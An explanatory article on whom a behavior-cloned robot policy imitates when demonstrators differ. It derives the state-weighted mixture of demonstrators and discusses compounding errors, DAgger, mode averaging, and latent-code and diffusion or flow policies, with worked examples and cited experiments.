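# Whom a behavior-cloned agent imitates when its demonstrators differ

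## Behavior cloning and how demonstrators differ

Behavior cloning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, to predict what a demonstrator did in each situation. The agent then acts on its own predictions. Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from examples of behavior instead of from a score. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method back to 1964. It is now a standard way to train robot arms.

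A robot might be trained to set cups down on a table by imitating recordings from three sources. Some come from an expert, who steers the arm by remote control and lowers each cup until it touches the table before opening the gripper. Others come from a novice, who works more slowly and often lets go a centimeter too early. The rest come from the robot itself, running an earlier version of its program. If all the recordings go into one file with no note of who made each one, it is unclear whom the robot will imitate after training.

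### The loss

A state is the information the agent has at a given moment, here the camera image and the position of the arm. An action is the command the agent sends next. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state, written π(a | s), or a trained program that acts by such a rule. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, and a demonstration is a trajectory used as training data. A demonstrator is any person or program whose recorded actions are used as training data.

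Training adjusts the policy to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

L(π) = −E[log π(a | s)]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action, averaged over all recorded pairs of state and action. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the policy gave its action probability 1, and the amount it adds grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

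Suppose that with the cup one centimeter above the table, 70% of the recorded actions keep lowering it and 30% let go. A policy that predicts 70 and 30 has a loss of 0.61 in that state. One that predicts an even split has 0.69, and one that leans further towards the majority, at 90 and 10, has 0.76. In general, if p(a | s) is the share of each action among those recorded in a state, the loss there splits into two parts:

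−Σ p(a | s) log π(a | s) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

The entropy H(p) measures how varied the recorded actions are, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ π) measures how far the policy is from the recorded distribution, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Minimizing the loss therefore means matching the distribution of demonstrated actions. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) states this equivalence for the limit of unlimited data. For continuous commands, many engineers instead use the squared error, which amounts to the same loss if the actions in each state follow a bell curve of fixed width around one value.

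The formula has no term for reward, skill or purpose, so the novice's early release counts as much as the expert's careful landing. Accordingly, the mathematical analysis by Foster, Block and Misra (2024) in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* lets the "expert" be any policy, good or bad, and leaves the reward unobserved. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, write that the usual algorithms treat all demonstrators as alike and learn the weaknesses of the poor ones. On pooled data, the policy tends towards a state-weighted mixture, in which each demonstrator's weight in a state is their share of the data from that state.

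### Skill, goal, information and style

Skill is the difference that researchers have measured best. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had six people steer a simulated arm, and labeled two of them Better, two Okay and two Worse according to their experience. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, used these recordings to compare how useful demonstrations from stronger and weaker operators are for training. In one task, the arm must place a square nut on a rod. With a limit of 25 seconds, policies needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the Worse pair as from the Better pair to succeed equally often. With 100 seconds, they needed 1.11 times as many.

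Most of the gap thus came from slowness, which the policies had learned from their demonstrators. In attempts that needed only one grasp, the Worse pair took 1.74 times as long as the Better pair to get from grasp to success, and the ratio was 1.95 for the policies trained on their data. Slowness explained less of the gap in a second task, moving a can between bins, where the multiple fell only from 1.88 to 1.61 with the longer limit. One person's skill can also vary from state to state. Beliaev and colleagues give the example of one demonstrator who is good at washing dishes and another who is good at vacuuming.

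Demonstrators may also want different things. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) used recordings of a person opening a simulated door. The simulator gives its highest reward for a fully open door, but the person decided when the task was done and might stop slightly short of that. Stopping short earns less reward and so looks like a lapse of skill, but the person was not pursuing that reward.

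A difference of information arises when a demonstrator acts on something the agent cannot observe. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an experiment with the video game Super Mario Bros. in which the demonstrator was a planning program. The program had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of each move, while the agent had only features of the screen image. Likewise, an operator standing beside the cup robot may know that a cup is full when the camera cannot show it. The data then contain two different actions for states that look the same to the agent.

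Two people with equal skill, the same goal and the same information can still differ in style, for example by approaching the table from different sides. Guo and colleagues found that pooling even the two Better operators' demonstrations hurt performance. With 40 demonstrations in total, policies trained on one of the two had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a policy trained on both. The researchers do not trace the cause, but a difference in style is a plausible one, since both operators were experienced.

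These kinds of difference look the same in the recordings. Releasing a cup early may be a novice's mistake, the habit of someone in a hurry, or the sound judgment of someone who knows the cup is plastic, and the loss is the same in each case.

### When the demonstrator is a program

Human demonstrations differ from those generated by programs. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people's actions may depend on their earlier actions and the control device as well as the current observation. People may also stop to think. Orsini and colleagues describe how, in the state where the pause happens, idling becomes the most probable action and the useful action becomes rare.

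In *Beyond Human Demonstrations*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) counted 3,007 such pauses in 4,500 human trajectories from a large set of simulated manipulation tasks. Policies trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error for a reward, produced none. One type, a diffusion policy, which builds each action by gradually removing noise, also performed a task almost identically every time, while people varied widely. A robot model trained on the diffusion policy's data succeeded in 81.9% of attempts, compared with 76.6% when trained on human data.

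Machine data can be noisy and varied. A more conventional policy in the same study jittered towards the end of its movements, and the model trained on its data reached only 69.3%. In *AeroManip-VLA*, a 2026 study of flying robots that handle objects, a policy trained by reinforcement learning found faster and more varied routes than the expert's. Mandlekar and colleagues made their machine data from copies of one program saved at intervals during its training, so a single program supplied demonstrations at a range of skill levels.

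Sometimes the demonstrator changes in the middle of a demonstration. *TANDEM* (2026), a system for collecting robot data, lets a planning program do the routine parts of a task and hands the difficult parts to a person, then stores everything as one demonstration. In *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the robot follows its own policy until a human operator takes over, and both kinds of action become training data. For recordings like these, labeling each file with who made it would not be enough to identify who chose each action.

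### Distribution shift and compounding errors

The loss is an average over the states the demonstrators visited. Once the agent acts on its own, its actions determine which states come next, and it may reach states that the demonstrations rarely cover, which is called distribution shift. If the robot tilts a cup slightly further than anyone did in the recordings, it has few examples to guide its next movement, so it errs again and tilts the cup further still. These compounding errors can make a policy perform badly even if it predicts the recorded actions very well.

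Ross and colleagues give the classic bound on how errors accumulate in behavior cloning. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs in a state drawn from the expert's demonstrations, and T the number of steps in the task. If errors didn't affect later states, the policy would make about Tε of them. But the first error can come at any of the T steps, and in the worst case the policy then errs at every remaining step, so the expected number of errors can reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that is 10 errors instead of 0.1.

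More of the same demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program on a person's driving to steer a kart in a racing game. It did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. The cloned Mario player often got stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped from a good distance, so the data had no example of what to do right next to one. *DreamVLA* (2026), which trains humanoid robots on simulated demonstrations, makes the same point about clean demonstrations.

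Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then lets that policy act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains on everything collected so far. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. For Mario, letting the expert take some of the actions in the early rounds helped slightly, because otherwise much of the new data showed Mario stuck in one place.

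DAgger's guarantee depends on how much damage a single error does. If one wrong action reduces performance by at most u when the expert takes over immediately, the learner's total shortfall relative to the expert grows roughly as uTε. This is a large improvement over behavior cloning when the expert can recover within a few steps, but the improvement disappears when an error is beyond repair, because u may then be as large as T.

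Labeling every state is awkward for a person. *TILDE* (2026), a paper on training robots with a teacher's help, describes common variants in which the person instead watches and takes control when the robot needs correcting. But a long takeover may lead the robot far from the states its policy would reach, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026). And a correction starts after the robot has gone wrong, so it shows how to recover but not what the robot should have done to avoid the mistake. *Mulligan* (2026), another data-collection method, addresses this by having the operator start again and demonstrate the whole task. DAgger also assumes there is an expert to ask. If several people with different habits answer, the new labels are as mixed as the old data.

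How badly errors compound depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. Foster and colleagues showed that with the logarithmic loss above, and a deterministic expert whose policy the agent can represent, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to T, not to its square. In that setting, asking the expert for more labels brings no general advantage without further assumptions. Their guarantees suit discrete choices, such as moves in a game or words in a text. A continuous command is never exactly right, and in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for smooth, deterministic policies the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system tends to settle down after a disturbance. In their experiments, committing to several actions at a time helped,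 as did diffusion policies. They also proved that cloning works well when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Pooling demonstrators might supply some of that spread, since people who work differently pass through different states.

### Whose actions, whose competence, whose goal

"Whom an agent imitates" can mean whose actions it reproduces, whose level of competence it reaches, or whose goal it serves. These may be different demonstrators.

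The loss directly affects whose actions the agent reproduces, which can be determined by comparing probabilities in each state. The agent's competence can be measured only by running it. Guo and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of the nut task, half from the Better pair of operators and half from the Worse pair. Given 100 seconds per attempt, these policies succeeded 47% of the time, less often than policies trained on 100 demonstrations from the Worse pair alone (52%) or the Better pair alone (57%).

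That comparison kept the number of demonstrations fixed. Mandlekar and colleagues instead added the Worse pair's 100 demonstrations to the Better pair's 100. Success on the same task fell from 59% to 47% for a policy that sees only the current state, but rose from 66% to 73% for one with a memory of recent states. So knowing exactly whose actions are in the data is not enough to predict how competent the agent will be.

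Whose goal the agent serves is a separate question. If the cup robot lets go too early, it copies the novice's action and lacks the expert's skill, but the novice wanted the cup to stand upright as much as the expert did. By contrast, a perfect clone of the person at the simulated door would stop where that person stopped and do what the person meant to do, but it would still lose points under the simulator's reward, which was never the person's goal.

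## How the data decide whom the agent imitates in each state

The state-weighted mixture follows from the loss if the recordings are unlimited, the model can represent any policy, and the agent sees only the current state. Real robots never meet these conditions exactly, but the ideal case shows where each demonstrator's influence comes from.

### Deriving the mixture

Let wᵢ be the share of the demonstrations that come from demonstrator i, and let dᵢ(s) be the average number of times that this demonstrator visits state s in one demonstration. Demonstrator i then contributes wᵢ dᵢ(s) visits to s per pooled demonstration, and takes action a in a fraction πᵢ(a | s) of them. Adding up over demonstrators and dividing by all visits to s gives the share of action a among the actions recorded there:

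p(a | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s) / Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ(s)

Minimizing the logarithmic loss means matching this share in every state, so the cloned policy is

π(a | s) = Σᵢ p(i | s) πᵢ(a | s), with p(i | s) = wᵢ dᵢ(s) / Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ(s)

The weight p(i | s) is the probability that a randomly chosen recording of state s came from demonstrator i. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, give the same formula for demonstrators who differ in anything the recordings leave out, such as goals or instructions. They point out that ordinary cloning on the pooled data is enough to produce this weighting. The model can learn it without identifying who made each recording, because the counts it fits already reflect the weights.

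The formula also applies to language models trained on text by several experts, as in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For these models, the state is the text so far, and an expert's weight is the probability that this text came from that expert.

### The tipped cup

The weights depend only on how much data each demonstrator supplied and how often that demonstrator was in the state, not on the demonstrator's skill. This matters most in states that follow a mistake.

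Suppose that novices tip the cup in 40% of their demonstrations and experts in 2%, and that each tipped cup adds the same number of steps to the recordings. With equal numbers of demonstrations, the novices' weight in the tipped state is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02), or 95%. If experts supply 90% of the demonstrations, the novices' weight is still (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02), or 69%.

| Experts' share of demonstrations | Novices' weight, cup upright | Novices' weight, cup tipped |
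|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 95% |
| 90% | 6% | 69% |
| 95% | 3% | 51% |
| 99% | 1% | 17% |

Novices reach the tipped state 20 times as often as experts, so the two groups have equal weight there only if the data contain 20 expert demonstrations for each novice one. With 90% expert data, the robot imitates almost only experts while the cup is upright, but mainly novices once it has tipped the cup.

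When novices supply most of the data for a state, the harm depends on how they act there. Suppose experts straighten a tipped cup 95% of the time, while novices do so 30% of the time and otherwise let go. If novices supply about 70% of the tipped-cup data, the robot straightens the cup only half the time, even if experts supply 90% of the data overall. If practice had made the novices good at rescuing cups, the same mix of data would do no harm.

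A demonstrator who spends longer in a state, for example by hesitating, also gets more weight in that state. In the nut task of Guo and colleagues, demonstrations from the Worse pair of operators lasted 1.93 times as long as those from the Better pair, so the Worse pair supplied 66% of the training sequences in a training set with equal numbers of demonstrations from each pair.

*AWLS* (2026), a study of generative robot policies, tested a mixture of good and bad demonstrations. The researchers added noise to an expert program's actions until its success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 20%, then mixed the noisy demonstrations with clean ones. The cloned policy's trajectories spread across both groups, as the formula predicts.

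### Average occupancy and average return

The mixture reproduces the demonstrators' average occupancy, meaning how often they visit each state and take each action there. To see why, let D(s, a) be the average number of times per pooled demonstration that someone takes action a in state s, and let D(s) be the average number of visits to s. Every visit to a state s′ is either the start of an episode or the result of an action somewhere else, so

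D(s′) = P₀(s′) + Σ D(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

Here P₀ is the probability of starting in s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum runs over all states and actions. The cloned policy takes action a on a fraction D(s, a) / D(s) of its visits to s, so the demonstrators' visit counts also satisfy the equation for the clone's visits. If demonstrations have a finite average length, the equation has only one solution on the states they reach, so the clone's average counts equal the demonstrators'. The appendix to *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) shows the one-step version, in which the clone's probabilities of moving between states are averages of the demonstrators', weighted by p(i | s).

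Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved the result for a much wider class of data, including data from demonstrators whose actions depend on everything that happened earlier in the episode.

If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the expected return (the total reward per episode) is the sum of D(s, a) times the reward over all state-action pairs. The clone's expected return is therefore the average of the demonstrators' returns, weighted by their shares of the demonstrations. Slow demonstrators get no extra weight, although they supply more of the recorded steps.

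In the cup example, the clone fails as often as its demonstrators do on average. Experts tip the cup in 2% of episodes and fail to straighten it in 5% of those, so they fail in 0.1% of episodes. Novices fail in 28%. With equal numbers of demonstrations from each group, the average is 14%. The clone tips the cup in 21% of episodes and straightens it in 33% of those, so it also fails in 14%.

An equal average of the policies would instead give each demonstrator the same weight in every state, however rarely that demonstrator went there. The robot in the cup example would do better with this average. It would straighten tipped cups 62.5% of the time and fail in only 8% of episodes, because the experts would have half the weight in the states where they are most useful. But a program cannot compute this average from pooled recordings without knowing who made each one.

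The equal average can also fail badly. Suppose one demonstrator always goes to the kitchen and washes dishes perfectly, another always goes to the living room and vacuums perfectly, and neither can do the other's job. The state-weighted mixture goes to each room half the time and always succeeds, because the demonstrator who washes dishes never enters the living room and so has no weight there, and likewise for the other in the kitchen. The equal average also goes to each room half the time, but once there it picks the incompetent demonstrator's action half the time.

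Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, draw the same contrast for demonstrators with several objectives. The return from the average occupancy lies on the straight line between the demonstrators' returns, while the return from the average policy can fall well below it. Even a return on the line may be a poor compromise if the objectives conflict.

The guarantee of an average return compares the clone with its demonstrators in the states they entered. If every demonstrator instead has to answer the same questions, including those outside their field, the mixture can do better than any of them. Abreu and colleagues show that, with two experts, this requires that the better expert on a question contributes more of the data on it, on average across questions. This condition is plausible for lawyers and cryptographers, since lawyers write more about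 law than cryptographers do. In the tipped-cup state, by contrast, most of the data come from the less able group.

### Switching demonstrators in mid-episode

The clone can match the demonstrators' visit counts and still produce episodes unlike any of their demonstrations. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and two actions, one that continues the episode and one that ends it. For the robot, suppose a demonstrator always waits nine steps and opens the gripper on the tenth. If the state looks the same throughout, the clone opens the gripper with probability 1/10 at every step. Its episodes last ten steps on average, like the demonstrator's, but one in ten ends on the first step and about 4% last more than 30 steps.

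With several demonstrators, the clone can also combine one person's beginning with another's ending. In a two-step task, for example, one demonstrator fills each cup with water and then sets it upright on a tray, while the other leaves each cup empty and turns it upside down on a drying rack. They supply equal amounts of data, and after the first step the camera cannot show whether the cup is full.

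At the second step the clone sees a state that the two demonstrators visited equally often, so it chooses the tray or the rack with equal probability. Half its cups are full and half end up on the rack, as in the data. But in a quarter of episodes it puts a full cup upside down on the rack, which neither demonstrator did. In another quarter it puts an empty cup on the tray.

The average-return result does not rule out the spill, because how bad it is to turn a cup over depends on whether the cup is full, and the agent's state doesn't include that. If the camera showed the water, all the data for a full cup would come from the demonstrator who uses the tray, and the clone would imitate that person. An agent that remembered its first step could also tell whether the cup was full.

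The clone can also switch demonstrators when the state contains everything that matters. Ghugare and colleagues use a small map with five locations. One demonstrator goes from location 1 through 3 to 4, and the other goes from 2 through 3 to 5. Neither demonstrator goes from 2 to 4, but the clone does so on half the episodes that start at 2. More recordings would not change this. If rewards depend only on the current location and action, the clone's average return still matches the demonstrators', but individual episodes can be better or worse than any demonstration.

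Ghugare and colleagues suggest thinking of the cloned policy as drawing a demonstrator at random at every step. If two demonstrators had equal weight at each of 100 steps, the clone would switch between them about 50 times. A policy that instead drew one demonstrator at the start and kept to it would reproduce whole demonstrations.

Many of these switches have no effect, since people often agree on what to do. Others are impossible because the demonstrators' paths have separated. If one operator approaches the table from the left and another from the right, the robot may choose either side at first. Once the arm is far to the left, nearly all the data there come from the first operator, so that operator has nearly all the weight. The robot will then stay with that operator's approach, even though it has no memory of choosing it. It can switch again when the two paths meet above the table.

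Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) make use of the new combinations in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*. They trained policies that take a goal as an extra input and tested them on navigation tasks that required joining parts of different recordings. Standard training takes each goal from later in the same recording, so it leaves out goals that can be reached only by switching between recordings. They trained a model to predict where the mixture of demonstrators could end up and used its predictions as additional goals. Average success rose from 31% to 79%.

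### When the data are limited

In the simplest setting, the cloned policy is a table of counts. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, write it as the number of times an action was recorded in a state divided by the number of recordings of that state. They cite a bound on how far its expected return falls short of the demonstrator's. With n demonstrations of T steps each, S possible states and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most proportional to

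T² S log n / n

Doubling the data roughly halves this bound. In the worst case, no method that lacks reward information can do much better.

The bound concerns average performance, so the weights in a rare state can be far from their ideal values. With 90 demonstrations from experts and 10 from novices, the data will contain about four tipped cups from novices and two from experts. There is a 16% chance that no expert demonstration includes a tipped cup, which would leave the clone with only novices to copy in that state.

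Small counts also make a policy's probabilities too extreme. If the recordings miss an action that people occasionally take, the table gives it probability zero. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that this can prevent trial and error from improving the policy later, because the policy never tries an action it would need to match the demonstrator. Their alternative spreads probability more widely where data are scarce and approaches ordinary cloning where data are plentiful.

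Pooling also makes the estimation harder. Foster and colleagues proved a favorable guarantee for long tasks, but they assumed a deterministic expert. A mixture of deterministic demonstrators is random wherever they disagree, so the guarantee does not directly apply.

Practice can be far from the ideal. Guo and colleagues found that a mixed training set for the nut task gave worse results than either pair's data alone. They estimated how many demonstrations the mixed set should need if each were as useful as it is among demonstrations from its own pair. With the 25-second limit, the mixed set needed 13% more than they estimated.

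The longer recordings of the Worse pair do not seem to explain the excess. In a separate experiment, the researchers drew every demonstration equally often during training, whatever its length, and the excess was 14%, compared with 15% under the usual procedure. This does not equalize the weights within each state, however, because the Worse operators still supply most of the data in states visited mainly by them. The policies also had a memory of recent states, so the formula for an agent that sees only the current state does not strictly apply.

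### When the model is too simple

A flexible model can follow one demonstrator in one state and another demonstrator in the next. A model with few adjustable parameters may have to compromise across states. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, analyze an extreme case in which the policy's average action is a single number θ times the state. The data contain several behaviors, each in its own region of states and each with its own ideal number θᵢ. If the states in each region are of similar size, training gives

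θ = Σᵢ ρᵢ θᵢ

where ρᵢ is the share of the data that shows behavior i. If 90% of the data call for θ = 1 and 10% call for θ = −1, the result is 0.8, and the agent moves the wrong way in all the states of the smaller group. Nobody disagreed about what to do in any state. Squared-error losses can cause a similar blend within a single state, even in a flexible model.

For larger models, Parekh and colleagues derive an upper limit on the divergence from the demonstrated behavior instead. If the average divergence is L, the divergence on behavior i can be as large as L / ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is that behavior's share of the data. An average of 0.01 allows a divergence of 0.1 on a behavior that makes up 10% of the data, and of 1 on a behavior that makes up 1%. A low overall loss is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned a rare behavior, such as what to do with a tipped cup.

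Their experiments with a simulated arm are consistent with this. The arm had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table, and learned from 63 demonstrations by an expert program. When the researchers cut the demonstrations for one position from 21 to 9 and added more for the others, success at that position fell significantly. The cut reduced both the amount of data for that position and its weight in training, so the result does not show that limited capacity caused the drop.

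Errors can also grow over time when none of the available policies matches the demonstrator exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case by measuring the distance between the distributions of whole trajectories. They found that minimizing the logarithmic loss could select a policy whose squared distance from the demonstrator grew in proportion to the number of steps, up to the maximum, even when another available policy was close to the demonstrator.

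One of their examples of a mismatch is an expert who uses the episode's history and a model that sees only the current state. In pooled data, actions depend statistically on the history even if no demonstrator uses it. The same person normally acts throughout a demonstration, so earlier actions help to predict later ones, and a policy without memory cannot reproduce this dependence.

### States that nobody visited

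If no demonstrator visited a state, every dᵢ(s) is zero and the formula for the weights becomes 0/0. This doesn't matter in the ideal case, because a clone with the demonstrators' occupancy never reaches such a state. But a real clone does reach such states through its errors, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

In a state that no demonstrator visited, the agent's behavior depends on the model and how it was trained. Wagenmaker and colleagues' table gives all actions equal probability, and Sheebaelhamd and colleagues make the same choice but note that it is arbitrary. A neural network instead extends the patterns it learned from other states. If the robot tips a cup further than anyone did in the recordings, the most similar examples are tipped cups, mostly from novices, so the robot may well keep acting like a novice.

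Removing the novices' demonstrations would remove their influence on the agent, but also most of the examples of tipped cups. *EgoRecovery* (2026), a study of how robots learn to recover from failures, shows how such a gap can hurt performance. Policies trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations never recovered when the researchers started them in a failed state, and adding 300 successful human demonstrations made no difference. Adding 50 robot demonstrations of recovery raised the success rate to 52.5%. Those demonstrations showed deliberate recoveries, so a novice's tipped cups would help in the same way only if the novice usually straightened them.

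## What happens when demonstrators choose incompatible actions

A policy can reproduce the state-weighted mixture only if it can give probability to several separate actions in the same state. Many robot policies cannot, because they output a single command, such as a steering angle. Training with squared error moves that command towards the average of the demonstrators' actions.

Suppose the recordings show cars approaching a tree. In 70% of them the driver steers 30 degrees left, and in 30% the driver steers 30 degrees right. If the policy outputs an angle of f degrees, counting left as positive, its average squared error is

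0.7 (f − 30)² + 0.3 (f + 30)² = (f − 12)² + 756

Training can reduce only the first term, which is zero at f = 12. The cloned car therefore steers 12 degrees left and may hit the tree that every driver avoided. The left and right swerves are two modes, or separate groups of actions demonstrated in the same state. Data with several modes are called multimodal. Mode averaging is the prediction of an action that lies between modes and that no demonstrator would take.

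Predicting a bell curve, or Gaussian, instead of a single angle does not help. Training with the logarithmic loss centers the curve at the same 12 degrees and gives it a standard deviation of about 27 degrees, the square root of 756. About a quarter of the angles drawn from this curve lie within 10 degrees of straight ahead, where no driver steered.

The problem is that the curve has only one peak. A policy that predicted a probability for each bin of angles would learn 70% and 30% from the same loss. But Machado and Antonelo (2026) point out in *Diffusion-2BC* that bins make commands coarse and can separate parts of an action that belong together. For example, a policy with separate bins for each joint of a robot arm might combine one person's shoulder movement with another's wrist movement.

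Training on the absolute error gives the median instead of the mean. With a 70/30 split, the median is 30 degrees left, so the car copies only the majority. With an even split, every angle between the two swerves has the same absolute error, including the one that hits the tree.

The harm from averaging depends on what lies between the demonstrated actions. If half the operators set a cup down at one end of an empty table and half at the other, the middle is also a good place for it. Small deviations may also commit a policy to one branch, as Datres and colleagues suggest, just as a robot arm already far to the left keeps to the left-hand approach. If demonstrators passed a tree on both sides, however, a policy that is already close to the tree may commit to a side too late to avoid it.

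Machado and Antonelo note that a finite network trained on squared error may also produce only one of the demonstrated modes instead of their average. This is called mode collapse. An averaging policy imitates none of the demonstrators in that state, while a collapsed policy imitates one group of them.

### Policies with a latent code

One way to keep modes apart is to give the policy an extra input, a short list of numbers called a latent code. In a conditional variational autoencoder, an encoder network takes the state and the demonstrated action during training and outputs a code. A decoder network learns to reconstruct the action from the state and the code. For the car, one number would be enough, positive for left and negative for right.

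When the car drives on its own, there is no demonstrated action to encode. The program instead draws a code at random from a distribution called the prior and decodes it into an action. This works only if the codes from training resemble the codes drawn later, so the loss includes a penalty for the difference:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL(encoder's codes ‖ prior)

The number β sets the strength of this penalty, which is a form of regularization.

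The penalty discourages the code from carrying information about the action, which is the code's purpose. Datres and colleagues use the fact that the average divergence equals the information the code carries about the action beyond what the state already shows, plus the mismatch between the codes as a whole and the prior. To tell K equally likely modes apart without error, the code must carry at least log K nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). That is 0.69 nats for two modes, 1.39 for four and 2.77 for sixteen. The unequal split at the tree needs 0.61 nats.

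If the decoder may produce the wrong mode with probability ρ, the requirement for K equally likely modes falls to

log K − H(ρ) − ρ log(K − 1)

where H(ρ) is the entropy of an event with probability ρ. With two modes and 10% errors, this comes to 0.37 nats.

Strong regularization limits how much information the code can carry. A policy can always ignore the code, which brings the divergence to zero and leaves some reconstruction error C. The best solution's loss is therefore at most C. If β is the weight on the divergence, then β times the best solution's divergence is also at most C, so its code carries at most C / β nats. In a simulated task with two routes, Datres and colleagues measured C at 0.459, which means the code cannot carry 0.37 nats if β exceeds 1.25.

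In practice, the modes disappeared well below the theoretical limit. With two routes, the policy succeeded in 90% of attempts at β = 0.1, 17% at 0.31 and none at 0.62. In a task with four routes, where the limit was 0.36, it succeeded in 94% of attempts at β = 0.01, 73% at 0.02 and none at 0.04. Once the code carries no information, the decoder can use only the state, so it averages the routes as ordinary regression does.

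A very small β causes a different problem. At β = 0.001 the code distinguished the two routes perfectly, but success was only 77%, compared with 96% at 0.01, probably because codes drawn from the prior no longer resembled those the decoder was trained on.

ACT, a policy of this type for two-armed robots, has a default β of 10. Datres and colleagues conclude that this setting is likely to produce policies with a single mode. In their two-route task, it would leave at most 0.05 nats of information in the code. The figure for another program depends on how it scales its reconstruction error.

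A gentler penalty compares the prior with all the codes pooled, rather than with the code for each action. The codes for left and right can then stay in separate regions, but a code drawn from the prior may land in a region that the decoder never learned to decode. With one such penalty, 72% of the codes from the encoder gave valid paths across the four test tasks, compared with 57% of the codes drawn from the prior.

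A latent code records what a demonstrator did, but not necessarily who the demonstrator was. If an expert and a novice both pass the tree on the left, there is no reason for their codes to differ unless their steering differs in some other way.

### Policies that turn noise into actions

The other way to keep modes apart is to start from random numbers and transform them into an action. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to wide attention in robotics. The method adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions and trains a network to predict the noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in repeated steps. Flow matching, a closely related method, draws a straight line from a noise sample to a demonstrated action and trains a network to predict the direction and speed of travel along the line. To act, the policy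 starts from a random point and follows those predictions.

Both methods can avoid averaging actions even though they normally train their networks with squared error. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network in flow matching averages directions of travel instead. The variety in actions comes from the random starting point, which acts as an additional input.

In the tree example, a very noisy steering angle gives little information about which swerve it came from, so the best estimate of the clean angle is close to 12 degrees left. As the noise shrinks, an angle that leans left becomes much more likely to have come from a left swerve, and the estimate moves towards 30 degrees left. When the action is a single steering angle, a perfect flow keeps the starting values in order. It sends the highest 70% to the left swerve and the rest to the right one, so the starting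 noise determines which group of drivers the car imitates.

The user of an ordinary flow policy cannot directly control this choice. In *Source-Lifted Flow Matching for Intervenable Multimodal Imitation*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a policy with a small set of selectable starting distributions. On an obstacle-avoidance task, they compared pairs of attempts that were identical up to a decision point, then changed only the selected starting distribution. The change altered the later route in 91.1% of the pairs.

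A perfect flow has to be extremely steep at the boundary between the two groups, because a tiny change in the noise there changes the steering by 60 degrees. Neural networks are smoother than that. If the action can change by at most L per unit change in the noise, and the smallest distance between two modes is Δ, then starting points that lead to different modes must be at least Δ / L apart. Noise that falls in the gap between them produces actions between the modes.

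Suppose the two swerves are equally likely and the noise follows a standard bell curve. If one unit of noise can change the steering by at most 60 degrees, the gap is at least one unit wide and contains 38% of the noise. If the policy can be ten times as steep, the gap can shrink until it contains only 4%. Datres and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off:

L × B ≥ (N − 1) × (Δ / 2) × φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

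B is the probability of an action outside every mode, and N is the number of modes that each receive more than a chosen probability τ. The functions φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A separate result limits N to at most one plus a multiple of L / Δ. A smooth policy therefore cannot put much probability on many widely separated modes, and methods that keep networks smooth can cause mode collapse.

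### Tests with known modes

Datres and colleagues tested these ideas on four simulated navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The policy had to output a complete 60-step path from one picture, so it could not correct a poor start. The table gives the share of attempts that avoided the obstacles and followed a valid route to the end.

| Policy | 2 routes | 4 routes | 16 corridors | 16 goals |
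|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent code (variational) | 96% | 94% | 47% | 48% |
| Diffusion | 100% | 89% | 41% | 44% |
| Flow matching | 94% | 91% | 44% | 49% |

Regression averaged the routes and failed every time. The other policies found nearly all of the routes in every task, but in the tasks with 16 routes, more than half of their paths were invalid. Measurements of the flow policy fit the trade-off. Its estimated steepness relative to the distance between modes was 7.9 and 17.7 in the two easier tasks, where almost no noise led to invalid paths, but only 1.7 and 2.6 in the tasks with 16 routes.

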